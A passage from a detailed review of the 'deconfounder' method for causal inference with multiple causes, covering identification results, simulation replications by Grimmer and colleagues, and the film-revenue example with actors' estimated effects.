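A further outcome can also help identify the effects. D'Amour suggests that if two outcomes share a confounder and are otherwise unrelated, each can serve as a proxy when the analyst studies the other. *The Promises of Parallel Outcomes* (2020) develops this idea for several outcomes that share a categorical confounder. It proves that with at least two continuous outcomes, the effects are identifiable without a parametric model, however many categories the confounder has. One of the theorem's two conditions is needed only to select the right answer from a finite number of candidates,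 so if it fails, the data still narrow the answer to those candidates.

Extra data on the causes can also help correct for selection bias. In some genetic studies, researchers have many people's genomes but can afford to measure the trait in only some of them, who may not be typical. *Multiple Causes* extends the proxy theorem to this case. The analyst fits the factor model to everyone and the outcome model to the selected people. She must have measured all single-cause confounders, and selection must depend on nothing except the confounders.

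### Restricting the form of the outcome model

Imai and Jiang also propose a parametric solution. Their example has three causes and one confounder Z, each of which is either 0 or 1, and an additive outcome model:

E[Y(a) | Z] = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + β₃a₃ + σZ

Because the causes are independent of one another given Z, their joint distribution determines how Z relates to them, except for which group is labelled 0 and which 1. The observed average outcome for each combination of causes is given by the outcome model with Z replaced by E[Z | A]. If E[Z | A] is not a linear function of the causes, a regression can separate its contribution from their linear effects.

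For example, let Z be 1 for half of all patients, and suppose 70 percent of patients with Z = 1 and 30 percent of those with Z = 0 take each of three drugs. The share of patients with Z = 1 is 7 percent among those on no drugs, 30 percent on one, 70 percent on two and 93 percent on all three. It rises by about 23 points, then 40, then 23. Suppose the average outcome rises by 3.27, then 5, then 3.27. Drugs with constant, additive effects cannot produce the larger middle step, so it must come from Z. The middle step in the outcome is 1.73 larger than the others, and the middle step in the share is 0.173 larger, so σ, the effect of Z on the outcome, is 10. Z accounts for 4 of the 5 points in the middle step, which leaves an effect of 1 for each drug.

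The analyst can check that E[Z | A] is nonlinear, but she cannot fully check that the drugs' effects are additive, because non-additive effects without confounding could produce the same averages. This would happen if a second drug added 5 points and a first or third added 3.27. The method also does not work when Z and the causes are all normal, because E[Z | A] is then exactly linear, which produces the ambiguity in D'Amour's linear example.

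The deconfounder excludes cases in which causes affect one another, but Imai and Jiang's approach can handle some of them. In their example with four causes, the first affects two of the others, and the analyst can still estimate the effects of the remaining three while holding the first fixed.

Kong, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Identifiability of causal effects with multiple causes and a binary outcome*, keep the normal causes and confounder but consider an outcome that is either 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 when

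T ≤ α + β·A + γU

where T is random noise whose distribution the analyst knows. If T has a logistic distribution, this is logistic regression, and if T is normal, it is probit regression. Given the causes, U equals a weighted sum of them plus a normal remainder, which acts as additional noise. The curve that relates the causes to the probability of the outcome therefore reflects the distribution of T combined with normal noise. If T is logistic, the added noise changes the shape of the curve, and the shape shows how much noise there is and hence how large γ is. If T is normal, the combination is also normal, so the shape gives no information.

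Kong and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the effects are identifiable if and only if T is neither normal nor constant. The first condition is that the probability of the outcome varies with the causes, which can be checked in the data. The second is that U influences at least three causes, and the analyst knows, for at least one of them, whether U pushes it in the same direction as the outcome. The result requires a single hidden variable. With several, the factor model no longer determines their weights, and in general infinitely many sets of effects fit the data.

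The choice between a logistic and a normal T matters a great deal here, although it rarely does in ordinary regression. After rescaling, the two cumulative distributions differ by less than one percentage point everywhere, so the result depends on a very small difference in shape that would take a lot of data to measure. In Kong and colleagues' simulations, their estimates still beat naive regression and were somewhat robust to errors in the outcome model. They caution that identification depends on the parametric assumptions about both the causes and the outcome.

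### A confounder with finitely many categories

Saha, Bates and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*, assume that U takes K values, such as a few types of patient. They need at least three causes that are independent of one another given U. The joint distribution of three causes is then a weighted sum of K products:

P(a₁, a₂, a₃) = sum over u of π_u × P(a₁ | u) × P(a₂ | u) × P(a₃ | u)

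Here π_u is the share of units in category u. With only two causes, the joint probabilities form a matrix, and many different sets of products add up to it. With three, they form a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Its decomposition into such products is unique, except for the order of the categories, if for each cause no category's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. A yes-or-no cause can therefore meet this condition with at most two categories.

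The method has four steps:

1. Decompose the tensor to estimate the shares π_u and the distribution of each cause within each category.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate w_u(a), the probability that a unit with causes a belongs to category u.
3. Regress the outcome on the products of these probabilities with a set of known functions ξ(a).
4. Average the fitted outcomes for the chosen causes over the categories, with weights π_u.

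Step 3 contains the assumption that avoids the impossibility theorem. Within each category, the average outcome must be a combination of functions that the analyst has specified in advance:

E[Y | A=a, U=u] = γ_u·ξ(a)

The functions could be a constant and the three causes, which would give each category its own baseline and three effects. D'Amour's theorem does not cover models with this kind of parametric restriction. In the earlier table of mildly and severely ill patients, the unknown share p could differ for every combination of drugs, whereas here the same few coefficients have to account for all the combinations. The method also requires that no product in step 3 be a linear combination of the others, which the analyst can check after estimating w_u(a).

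The data's ability to test the outcome model depends on the number of distinct combinations of causes. Three yes-or-no causes produce eight average outcomes, one for each combination. With two categories, the linear model has eight unknown coefficients, so it generally fits any eight averages perfectly, whether or not it is correct. If the analyst allows two of the causes to interact, there are ten unknowns and no unique solution. Causes with more values give more averages, which leaves some room to test the model.

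Saha and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two categories and three causes of five values each. The first cause had an effect of 0.5 in one category and 1.5 in the other, and the second had effects of 2.5 and −1. Over 100 runs at each sample size, the overall size of the estimated coefficients converged to the true value as the samples grew. The outcome model was correct by design, so the test does not show how much a wrong one would affect the estimates.

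The paper's error bounds and real-data analysis are for a related method with one cause and three proxies. Saha and colleagues used this method to study smoking during pregnancy and birth weight, with family income and each parent's education as proxies for social class. The data suggested three classes, with estimated smoking coefficients of −0.022, −0.027 and −0.024. They interpret this as a negative effect in every class, but every estimate is less than 1.5 standard deviations from zero. The method also assumes that the parents' education levels are unrelated within a class, which is doubtful for couples.

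### What shrinkage priors can identify

The shrinkage priors of Raykov and colleagues make a factor model less likely to store too much detail about the causes or to have a factor that describes only one cause. Raykov and colleagues acknowledge that these priors cannot establish ignorability, because the priors concern only the causes. To identify effects, their paper relies on narrowing the question.

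The weights in the factor model show the direction in which U moves the causes. In the three-cause example, all three rise together. Raykov and colleagues remove the variation in this direction and regress the outcome on what is left, which in the example is the differences between the causes. The two explanations in the table above give different effects for each cause, but in both, raising the first cause by 1 and lowering the second by 1 increases the outcome by 0.75. The restricted method estimates contrasts of this kind.

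It does not identify the effect of raising all three causes together. Raykov and colleagues obtain the full average potential outcome only by assuming that moving the causes in the confounded direction has no effect, and they must know that direction or estimate it accurately. In a separate theorem, they prove that the usual two-stage estimate of the full effects converges to the truth, assuming that ignorability and overlap hold given U, and that the outcome regression becomes accurate as the data grow.

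Simulations by Raykov and colleagues show both the benefit and the limit of the priors. One setting had 220 units, 200 causes, and a confounder that affected a tenth of the causes, alongside stronger factors that did not confound. The mean squared error of the estimated effects was 0.70 for naive regression, 0.24 for an ordinary factor model, and about 0.02 for two of the three shrinkage priors. The third prior did no better than naive regression. When they added a single-cause confounder, the error of the two successful priors rose to about 1.4. Adjusting for the true shared confounder gave about the same error, so recovering U more accurately could not have helped. These figures come from only three simulated sets of causes.

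Another of their experiments tested penalties on large coefficients. A penalty aimed at the confounded direction reduced the error in the estimated effects to below 0.4, compared with about 35 for a regression with no penalty. But this required tuning the penalty using the true effects. When they tuned it by how well the model predicted held-out outcomes, as analysts normally do, the error stayed at about 35. The confounded direction helps to predict the outcome, so tuning for prediction tends to keep it.

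Raykov and colleagues also examined 802 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They compared the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in the disease, across diagnostic groups. As a benchmark, they adjusted for proteins in the spinal fluid, which are informative but require an invasive test. They then withheld these measurements and fitted factor models to age, education, a genetic risk factor and a brain scan. Estimates using the best shrinkage prior differed from the benchmark by an average of 25 cubic millimetres, compared with 63 for simply adjusting for the scan. Another prior produced a factor almost identical to age. The result shows that a substitute can partly replace a known measurement. It doesn't show that either gives the causal effect, because the benchmark is also only an adjusted comparison.

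### Reporting a range of effects

An analyst who accepts none of these additional assumptions can still do a sensitivity analysis, reporting every effect consistent with the data. D'Amour considers data with several causes well suited to this. The factor model is a compromise between assuming no hidden confounding and allowing confounding of any form. The analyst can also fit the best model to the data first and consider its causal implications afterwards.

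In the example with coefficients of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, the maximum errors from the formula of Zheng and colleagues are the same as before, 1 for each cause and 3 for all three together:

| Change | Naive estimate | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the first cause by 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Raise the second cause by 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 to 1.75 |
| Raise the third cause by 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
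| Raise all three by 1 | 2.75 | −0.25 to 5.75 |
| Raise the first and lower the second by 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first cause has a positive effect however strong the shared confounding is. The other two may be harmful, useless or helpful.

The analyst can narrow these ranges by judging how strong the confounder could plausibly be. For the second cause to have no effect, U would have to account for 56 percent of the variance in the outcome that the naive regression leaves unexplained. For the third cause, 25 percent would be enough. If the analyst is confident that U accounts for less than 25 percent of this variance, she can conclude that all three effects are positive. She cannot get this limit from the data, but experts can discuss it, perhaps by comparing U with confounders they have measured.

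The ranges are valid only if the factor model is correct and there are no unmeasured single-cause confounders. Such a confounder could move an effect outside its range without being detectable in the data.

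## Simulations with known effects, and the comparison with ordinary regression

Researchers set the causal effects in a simulation, so they can measure the error in each method's estimates. Wang and Blei tested the deconfounder this way in one study with two causes and another with 100,000, and reported smaller errors than with naive regression. Grimmer and colleagues reran these and four other simulations and found no consistent advantage. They also proved that if the deconfounder's assumptions hold, naive regression's estimates approach the true effects as the number of causes grows.

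### Smoking and medical expenses

Wang and Blei took three variables from a 1987 American survey of 9,708 people: marital status, total exposure to smoking, and age when last smoking. They simulated each person's medical expenses as a weighted sum of the three plus noise, with weights drawn at random. Then they hid the age variable, which is related to the other two, and tried to recover the effects of marital status and exposure.

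A linear factor model of the two remaining causes scored 0.03 on the predictive check and failed. A quadratic model, in which each cause depends on Z and Z², scored 0.12 and passed. Wang and Blei also checked the outcome model, which scored 0.05 with the substitute confounder ẑ and 0.18 with the reconstructed causes. By their own rules, it was therefore better to use the quadratic model with one hidden variable, and to use the reconstructed causes in the outcome model.

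The errors in the table are in units of 0.01 and summed over the two effects. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, apart from rounding.

| Adjustment | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive regression) | 24.19 | 0.28 | 24.48 |
| Linear model, ẑ | 21.51 | 4.48 | 25.99 |
| Linear model, reconstructed causes | 20.02 | 4.77 | 24.80 |
| Quadratic model, ẑ | 17.77 | 5.59 | 23.36 |
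| Quadratic model, reconstructed causes | 11.55 | 5.95 | 17.51 |
| The same with three hidden variables | 13.62 | 8.91 | 22.53 |
| The same with one hidden variable and measured covariates | 14.47 | 7.55 | 22.03 |
| Age itself | 5.06 | 0.07 | 5.14 |

The version that the rules favoured had the lowest error of all the deconfounders. It halved the squared bias but made the variance about twenty times larger, so the total error fell by only 28 percent. Observing age reduced the total error by 79 percent. Adding extra hidden variables made the estimates less precise without reducing the bias, as did adding five measured covariates, such as education and seat belt use.

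In a further test, Wang and Blei added a third cause, equal to marital status plus random noise, so that one cause affected another. The method is not designed for this case. Both factor models still passed the predictive check, with scores of 0.28 and 0.20, higher than the quadratic model's score on the original data. The mean squared error was 41.90 without adjustment and between 41.80 and 46.96 with the deconfounder. The deconfounder reduced the bias but raised the variance to between 15 and 19. Wang and Blei treat a variance this large as a warning that overlap has nearly failed.

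The bias in the last row of the table is puzzling, because the regression with age observed has exactly the form of the model that generated the expenses and so should have none. Part of the explanation is that Wang, Zhang and Blei (2020), according to the notes to their *Reference implementation of the deconfounder*, calculated bias separately in each simulated data set and then averaged the results. Even an unbiased method gives an estimate that differs from the true value in any one data set, and this definition counts that difference as bias.

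If the model is right and accurately fitted, the average squared error should be about equal to the variance, 0.07. The reported error is about seventy times that, so most of it must come from how the researchers fitted or scored the regression. For example, their approximate fitting method may have stopped before reaching the best solution.

According to the same notes, the smoking code had a bug in how it handled held-out data when fitting the factor models, and the default number of draws for calculating bias and variance is now higher, at ten. The deconfounder's advantage over naive regression in this study was about 7 units. That advantage is weak evidence because of the bug and an unexplained error of 5 units in the benchmark.

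### A simulated genetic study

For the larger study, Wang and Blei simulated genomes of 100,000 variants for 1,000 to 5,000 people. They used several models of how populations mix, including some in which ancestry varies smoothly across a map. They sorted the people into groups according to their variants. The trait of person i in group c was:

Yᵢ = β₁aᵢ₁ + … + βₘaᵢₘ + λ_c + noise

Here λ_c is the same for everyone in group c. The group is the hidden confounder because it is related to both the variants and the trait. Ninety-nine percent of the effects β were zero, and the rest came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. In the noisier setting, the variants accounted for 10 percent of the trait's variance, the groups for 20 percent and noise for 70 percent. In the other setting, the shares were 40, 40 and 20 percent. Wang and Blei simulated 100 data sets for each model of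 the genomes, and repeated the study with a yes-or-no trait.

They compared five factor models, none of which had generated the data. Three were probabilistic principal component analysis, Poisson factorization and a deep exponential family with three layers. The others were logistic factor analysis, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and a Gaussian mixture, which assigns each person to one of several clusters. They also included a linear mixed model, which has no explicit factor model to check. Blei gave one set of results in a 2022 talk on his work with Wang. The errors are root mean squared errors multiplied by 100:

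| Adjustment | Predictive score | Error, measured trait | Error, yes-or-no trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive regression) | – | 58.82 | 29.50 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.00 | 57.59 | 29.96 |
| Linear mixed model | – | 35.18 | 28.87 |
| Logistic factor analysis | 0.14 | 33.93 | 26.83 |
| Poisson factorization | 0.15 | 33.38 | 26.84 |
| Probabilistic principal components | 0.14 | 33.32 | 26.70 |
| Deep exponential family | 0.20 | 26.47 | 25.91 |
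| The true groups | – | 25.32 | 25.77 |

Here the deep exponential family did almost as well as adjusting for the true groups. In the noisier setting, the deconfounder often did better than adjusting for the true groups, presumably because its random errors were smaller, since no adjustment can remove more of the confounding than adjusting for the confounder itself. The genomes from the spatial models were the hardest. The deconfounder still improved on naive regression there, but its results were further from those with the true groups, and the predictive scores were closer to zero.

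An average over 100,000 effects is a poor measure of success when 99,000 of them are zero. If Wang and Blei drew the effects as they describe, an analyst who guessed that no variant had an effect would have had an error of about 5 in these units, because √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05. (If they kept only the largest 1 percent of the draws, the error would have been about 15.) That guess is useless to a geneticist, but its error is lower than that of every method in the table. Most of the error in the table therefore comes from variants with no effect, and a method can reduce it without estimating the effects of the other variants any better. When Grimmer and colleagues reran the study, the deconfounder was less accurate than naive regression for the variants with real effects.

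They also write in their 2020 draft that the deconfounder reduced error by at most 3 percent in Wang and Blei's genetics simulation. In the table above, the largest reduction is 55 percent for the measured trait and 12 percent for the yes-or-no trait. They may be referring to a different version of the results.

Wang and Blei also deleted a random share of the variants and estimated the effects of the rest with the deep exponential family. The more they deleted, the closer the model's error came to that of naive regression. They attribute this to confounders that affect several variants but only one of those still in the data. Another possible reason is that naive regression has fewer effects to estimate when there are fewer variants, so its error may shrink.

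### When naive regression removes the confounding by itself

Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2023), in *Naive regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, the journal version of the 2020 draft, proved that a regression that ignores the confounder can become unbiased as the number of causes grows. In the earlier one-factor example, where each of m causes equals the confounder U plus noise of variance 1, naive regression gives cause j its own effect plus a share of U's effect γ:

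βⱼ + γ/(m + 1)

The bias falls from γ/4 with three causes to γ/100 with 99, because a regression on all the causes already adjusts each one for the others, which together reveal U.

If the causes depend on U with different weights θⱼ, and their noise has variance σ², the bias for cause j is:

γθⱼ / (θ₁² + … + θₘ² + σ²)

The bias goes to zero if the sum of the squared weights grows without limit, a condition Grimmer and colleagues call **strong infinite confounding**. With several confounders, the sum must grow without limit for each of them. The condition can fail even when a confounder affects infinitely many causes. If the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the squared weights add up to only about 1.08, and some bias remains however many causes the analyst adds.

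Pinpointing in the linear model requires strong infinite confounding, so the deconfounder needs the very condition that makes naive regression unbiased.

The theorem also covers factor models and confounding that are not linear, provided each cause has a constant effect and the confounder's contribution is added to those effects. Naive regression must then be flexible too. For a cause of interest, it has three steps:

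1. Predict the cause from all the other causes with a flexible model, and subtract the prediction.
2. Do the same for the outcome.
3. Regress what remains of the outcome on what remains of the cause.

Pinpointing requires infinitely many causes, so the other causes still determine Z when one is removed. Step 1 therefore removes everything in that cause that is due to Z, and what remains is unconfounded. The analyst never has to choose, fit or check a factor model, which is the reason for the claim in the title that naive regression needs weaker assumptions. But flexible prediction from so many causes takes a lot of data.

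With a finite number of causes, neither method is guaranteed to be unbiased. In a second theorem, Grimmer and colleagues show that the deconfounder then remains biased even with unlimited units, except in rare cases where errors cancel exactly. The theorem applies to factor models with continuous distributions and to any outcome model in which the confounder's contribution is additive. The bias arises because the causes contain noise, so ẑ differs from Z. This difference is related to both the causes and the outcome, so it acts as an unmeasured confounder.

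### Small errors that add up

This theorem does not contradict D'Amour's result that adding causes need not reduce the ambiguity, because D'Amour let each weight and each effect shrink in proportion to 1/√m. If every weight is 1/√m, the squared weights add up to 1 for every m, so strong infinite confounding fails. With noise of variance 1, the bias of each coefficient is γ/(2√m). This bias goes to zero as m grows, but a true effect of b/√m shrinks at the same rate. With γ = 2 and b = 1, naive regression estimates every effect at twice its true value, for any number of causes. With γ = −4 and the same b, it gives every effect the wrong sign.

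Even under strong infinite confounding, the theorem covers only a fixed number of causes at a time. In the one-factor example, suppose the analyst wants the effect of raising all m causes by 1. The biases of the m coefficients add up to:

mγ/(m + 1)

The total bias is 0.75γ with three causes and 0.99γ with 99, and it approaches γ as m grows. Naive regression attributes a smaller share of U's effect to each cause as the number of causes increases, but the shares add up to almost all of that effect. With many causes, units in which every cause is higher by 1 also have U higher by almost exactly 1, so the regression cannot separate the effect of the causes from the effect of U.

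If the assumptions hold, an analyst could therefore rely on a very long list of drugs to estimate the effect of one of them. But for the effect of replacing a patient's entire treatment, the bias may be as large as the effect of the confounder itself. Bias also matters more when individual effects are small. A bias of 0.01 is harmless if the true effect is 1, but not if the effect is also 0.01, as it may be for a single genetic variant.

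### What the substitute confounder changes

In a linear model, the substitute confounder is a weighted sum of the causes, so an analyst cannot include it alongside all of them without some further device. Grimmer and colleagues worked out the bias that remains with each of the three devices in use. In the one-factor example, with unlimited units and β̄ as the average of the true effects, the biases are:

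| Method | Bias in the estimated effect of one cause |
|---|---|
| Naive regression | γ/(m + 1) |
| Random draws of the substitute confounder | γ/(m + 1) |
| Light penalty on large coefficients | (γ − β̄)/(m + 2) |
| One cause at a time, with ẑ | minus the average effect of the other causes |

Random draws do not change the bias. Each draw is ẑ plus computer-generated noise. The regression already has the information in ẑ, and the noise is unrelated to the outcome. With a limited number of units, the draws make the estimates worse, because a draw that is nearly a weighted sum of the causes makes the coefficients unstable. This is consistent with the smoking study, where the linear factor model gave a squared bias close to that of naive regression but a variance sixteen times larger.

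A penalty pulls the estimates towards zero, which helps if confounding has pushed them away from zero. With three causes and γ = 2, naive regression has a bias of 0.5. The penalty reduces this bias to 0.2 if the average true effect is 1, but increases it to 0.6 if the average true effect is −1. The analyst cannot tell which case applies without knowing the effects she is trying to estimate.

Estimating one cause at a time completely removes the influence of U in this example, but introduces a different error. Holding ẑ fixed means holding the sum of the causes fixed, so when one cause rises by 1, the others must fall by 1 in total. The estimate for the cause under study then includes the effect of that fall. Adding more causes does not reduce this error. Grimmer and colleagues simulated data in which every cause had an effect of 10, and the typical error of this version was 10 with three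 causes and still 10 with 200. The error of naive regression fell from 0.333 to 0.011 over the same range. When every effect was 100, the error of the one-cause-at-a-time version was 100.

The error does shrink if the effects of the other causes average out to zero. When the effects were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the error fell from 0.611 with three causes to 0.033 with 200, although naive regression again reached 0.011. Geneticists who adjust for principal components estimate effects this way, so they rely not only on shared ancestry but also on the assumption that the effects of the other variants average out to zero. That assumption may be reasonable if most variants have no effect on the trait.

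### Rerunning the six simulation designs

Grimmer and colleagues reran every simulation in the deconfounder papers for which they could obtain the data. These were the smoking and genetics studies, two simulations from a medical paper, and two from tutorials that Wang and Blei's group had posted online. Grimmer's team used more stable fitting methods and varied parameters that the original studies had held fixed.

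The medical simulations come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The Medical Deconfounder*, which applies the method to patients' prescriptions. The simpler one has 1,000 patients and two drugs:

Z ~ Normal(0, 1)

A₁ ~ Normal(0.3Z, 1), A₂ ~ Normal(0.4Z, 1)

Y ~ Normal(0.5Z + 0.3A₂, 1)

Only the second drug has an effect. Zhang and colleagues reported results for a single simulated data set. Grimmer and colleagues generated 1,000 and compared naive regression with two deconfounders. One was the original version, with random draws of the substitute confounder. The other was their own faster version, which used ordinary principal components and a penalty chosen by its success in predicting held-out outcomes. The root mean squared errors were:

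| Method | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive regression | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| Original deconfounder | 0.690 | 0.897 |
| Deconfounder with penalty | 0.031 | 0.149 |
| Deconfounder with penalty, when drug 1 has an effect of −0.3 | 0.191 | 0.106 |

The original deconfounder had about the same bias as naive regression, but its estimates varied more than twenty times as much from one data set to the next.

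The penalised version seemed to beat naive regression, especially for the first drug, but that drug's true effect was zero and a penalty pulls estimates towards zero. When Grimmer and colleagues changed the effect to −0.3, its error for that drug rose to 0.191, and it did slightly worse than naive regression over the two drugs together. The error of naive regression does not depend on the true effects. In the other medical simulation, Zhang and colleagues had found a slightly smaller error for the deconfounder than for naive regression, but the replication found a slightly larger one.

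One of the tutorials shows how a nonlinear model can help. It has 10,000 units and two causes, and each pair among the two causes and the confounder has correlation ρ = 0.4. The average outcome is:

0.4 + 0.2A₁² + A₂² + 0.9Z²

A regression on A₁² and A₂² alone is biased. The deconfounder adds ẑ², the square of a weighted sum of the causes, and this square includes the product A₁A₂. The causes do not interact in their effects on the outcome, so any contribution from this product must come from Z. The analyst has to know that the causes do not interact, because she would mistake an interaction for confounding.

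Grimmer and colleagues show that an analyst who knows this much can use ordinary regression. In this model, the expected value of Z given the causes is proportional to A₁ + A₂, so she can add (A₁ + A₂)² to the regression. This did as well as the deconfounder when ρ was positive and much better when ρ was negative. When two causes are negatively correlated, their first principal component is the difference A₁ − A₂, so the deconfounder adjusts for the wrong combination.

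Grimmer and colleagues concluded in their 2020 draft that the deconfounder does not consistently outperform naive regression. In the 2023 version, they concluded that neither method consistently outperforms the other and that different deconfounders have different kinds of bias. They recommend neither method as a replacement for careful research design.

### Whether predictive checks find the good estimates

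The predictive check was a useful guide in Wang and Blei's studies. It rejected the linear model in the smoking study. In the genetics results, it rejected the Gaussian mixture, which barely improved on naive regression for the measured trait. The deep exponential family scored highest on the check and had the lowest error of the factor models. But in the smoking test with a dependent cause, both models passed the check even though the deconfounder gave almost no improvement at best.

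In their own simulation, Grimmer and colleagues found that the check did not reliably indicate how accurate the deconfounder was or whether it would beat naive regression. They give a separate reason for each way of using the method. If the analyst estimates the effects of only some causes, the error depends on the effects of the others, about which the factor model contains no information. If she includes all the causes, the result depends on whether they are independent given ẑ, which the check is poorly suited to testing.

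In the one-factor example, the factor model is exactly right, so with enough data its score would be near 0.5 whatever γ and the causal effects are. The bias, however, can be anything from zero to very large, depending on those values. A high score therefore does not show that the estimates are accurate, though a low score is a good reason to reject a model, since a model that misdescribes the causes is unlikely to capture what they share.

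### When causes are as numerous as units

In his 2022 talk on the method he developed with Wang, Blei accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that pinpointing is hard to accept and that, under pinpointing, simple regression also works when there are many more units than causes. But he objected that the criticism leaves out data with fewer units than causes. He presented simulations with 1,000 units and up to 1,000 causes, comparing ordinary regression with a deconfounder that estimates the effects of a subset of the causes.

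Ordinary regression becomes imprecise as the number of causes approaches the number of units, and it has no unique solution when causes outnumber units. With n units and m normally distributed causes, the variance of each coefficient is roughly proportional to 1/(n − m − 1). With 1,000 units, the variance is about a hundred times larger with 990 causes than with 100. A deconfounder that estimates a few effects at a time avoids this problem because each regression includes only those causes and ẑ.

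Genetic studies are usually of this kind. Grimmer and colleagues do not cover them in their theorem, which lets the number of units grow without limit for each number of causes, and they note that real studies with many causes probably need even stronger assumptions. But Blei compared the deconfounder with a regression that had no penalty, which few analysts would use with so many causes. Grimmer and colleagues show that estimating one cause at a time with ẑ amounts to a penalised naive regression that leaves the main principal components of the causes unchanged and suppresses the rest. Any advantage over ordinary regression may therefore come from the penalty, and a fairer test would compare the deconfounder with other penalised regressions.

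## Film revenue: real data with no known answer

Wang and Blei also applied the deconfounder to the film producer's problem using real casts and revenues. Nobody knows how much any actor adds to a film's revenue, so they could not measure errors as they had in the simulations. Instead, they checked how well the model predicted the revenue of unusual films and whether the estimates made sense.

### The films and the factor models

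The data come from the TMDB 5000 Movie Dataset, a public collection of film records. Wang and Blei used the 901 actors with at least five films each and the 2,828 films in which they appeared. The films cover 18 genres and 58 languages, and more than 60 percent are in English. The outcome is the logarithm of revenue, so in the model an actor with effect β multiplies a film's revenue by e^β, whoever else is in the cast. If two actors each double revenue, the model implies that together they quadruple it.

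Wang and Blei tried four factor models of the casts, each with 50 hidden variables (the deep exponential family had further layers of 20 and 5). The threshold for passing the predictive check was a score of 0.1. The Gaussian mixture failed with a score below 0.01. Probabilistic principal component analysis (0.12), Poisson factorization (0.14) and the deep exponential family (0.15) passed narrowly. Even under the deep exponential family, about 85 percent of simulated casts were more probable than the real ones. Wang and Blei then regressed log revenue on the actual casts and the reconstructed casts.

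### Predictions for unusual films

An estimate of an actor's real effect should remain useful if studios change how they cast films. In the invented table of 100 films, casting the actor by lottery would lower the average revenue of films with him from $95 million to $74 million and raise the average of films without him from $50 million to $64 million. A producer who predicted revenue from the old averages would be wrong by $21 million and $14 million, while one who adjusted for genre would predict both new averages exactly.

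Wang and Blei could not change how studios cast, so they tested their models on films unlike most of the data. One test set was a tenth of the non-English films, and another was a tenth of the films outside comedy, action and drama. A third was a random sample of all films. Each model gives a probability distribution for each test film's log revenue. The model's score is the logarithm of the probability density at the film's actual revenue, averaged over the test set. A higher score is better, and a difference of 1 means that the actual revenues were typically 2.7 times as probable under one model as under the other.

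| Adjustment | Random films | Non-English films | Uncommon genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive regression) | −1.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| Measured covariates | −1.1 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Deconfounder, principal components | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Deconfounder, Poisson factorization | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Deconfounder, deep exponential family | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.3 |

On the random films, the deconfounder did slightly worse than naive regression. Wang and Blei expected this, because naive regression is well suited to predicting films like those used to fit it. On the unusual films, the deconfounder did much better than naive regression and better than adjusting for the measured covariates. Adding those covariates to the deconfounder changed its scores by at most 0.1.

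This is only indirect evidence about causal effects, because the tests changed the kind of film, not how studios cast them. Suppose the test set consisted of the 60 comedies in the invented table. The old averages of $95 million and $50 million would miss the average revenue by $45 million for comedies with the actor and $10 million for those without him, which averages about $16 million per film. Predictions of $74 million and $64 million, which reflect his true effect, would miss by $24 million in both cases, so the causally correct model would predict less accurately on this test.

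The score also depends on how uncertain a model's predictions are. Suppose two models predict the same log revenue for every film, but with standard deviations of 1 and 2. When the prediction is off by 0.5, the models score −1.04 and −1.64. When it is off by 2, they score −2.92 and −2.11. The second model does worse on ordinary films and better on unusual ones, as the deconfounder did, although both models contain the same effects for every actor. The deconfounder's estimates are usually less precise than those of naive regression, so wider predictions might explain part of its advantage. Wang and Blei report no separate measure of accuracy and no margins of error, and their non-English test set contained at most about 113 films.

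### Changes in the ranking of actors

Wang and Blei ranked the actors by their estimated effect on log revenue multiplied by the number of films they appeared in. The naive regression ranked stars such as Tom Cruise, Tom Hanks and Will Smith highest. The deconfounder, based on Poisson factorization, removed Arnold Schwarzenegger, Robert De Niro and Brad Pitt from the top 25 and added Owen Wilson, Nicolas Cage, Cate Blanchett and Antonio Banderas, who appear in fewer blockbusters. Estimates rose most for Stanley Tucci, Willem Dafoe, Susan Sarandon, Ben Affleck and Christopher Walken, who often work in smaller films.

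Wang and Blei also looked for the casts whose estimated contribution fell most after adjustment. The top 25 included all the *X-Men*, *Avengers* and *Ocean's* films. The data do not show whether a film belongs to a series, but this is a plausible confounder because a sequel has to bring back recurring characters and studios make one only if they expect it to be profitable. A successful adjustment should therefore lower the estimates for these casts.

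Grimmer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the factor model output that Wang and Blei had saved, and found much smaller changes in the ranking. The first nine actors were the same, in the same order, with and without the deconfounder. Liam Neeson replaced Leslie Mann in the top 25, and the other 24 actors, including Schwarzenegger, De Niro and Pitt, stayed in. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although a different way of fitting the outcome regression might explain the difference.

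### Stan Lee's cameos

Stan Lee, the comic-book writer who makes brief appearances in films based on his Marvel comics, topped both rankings. Grimmer and colleagues put his total screen time in these films at 200 seconds. The deconfounder estimated that his presence multiplied a film's revenue by 9.29. By that estimate, a film with Lee that earned $1 billion would have earned only about $108 million without him. His estimated contribution across all his films was $15.5 billion, which Grimmer and colleagues describe as most of the revenue of Marvel films.

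The table shows the estimated factor by which an actor multiplies revenue. Lee was outside the top 25 for the last two methods, so his figures there are upper limits calculated from the rankings.

| Actor | Naive regression | Deconfounder, saved factor model | Deconfounder, refitted factor model | Regression with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan Lee | 9.31 | 9.29 | below 3.1 | below 2.0 |
| John Ratzenberger | 9.26 | 8.29 | 11.13 | 3.55 |
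| Sacha Baron Cohen | 7.09 | 8.12 | 9.83 | 6.93 |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | 5.50 | 4.87 | 6.61 | 3.41 |
| Tom Hanks | 4.76 | 4.71 | 8.02 | 2.92 |
| Tom Cruise | 3.49 | 3.46 | 14.74 | 1.90 |

Naive regression produced almost the same estimate for Lee, so the deconfounder did not cause the problem or correct it. This fits the theoretical finding that the deconfounder, when it includes all the causes, makes largely the same adjustment as naive regression.

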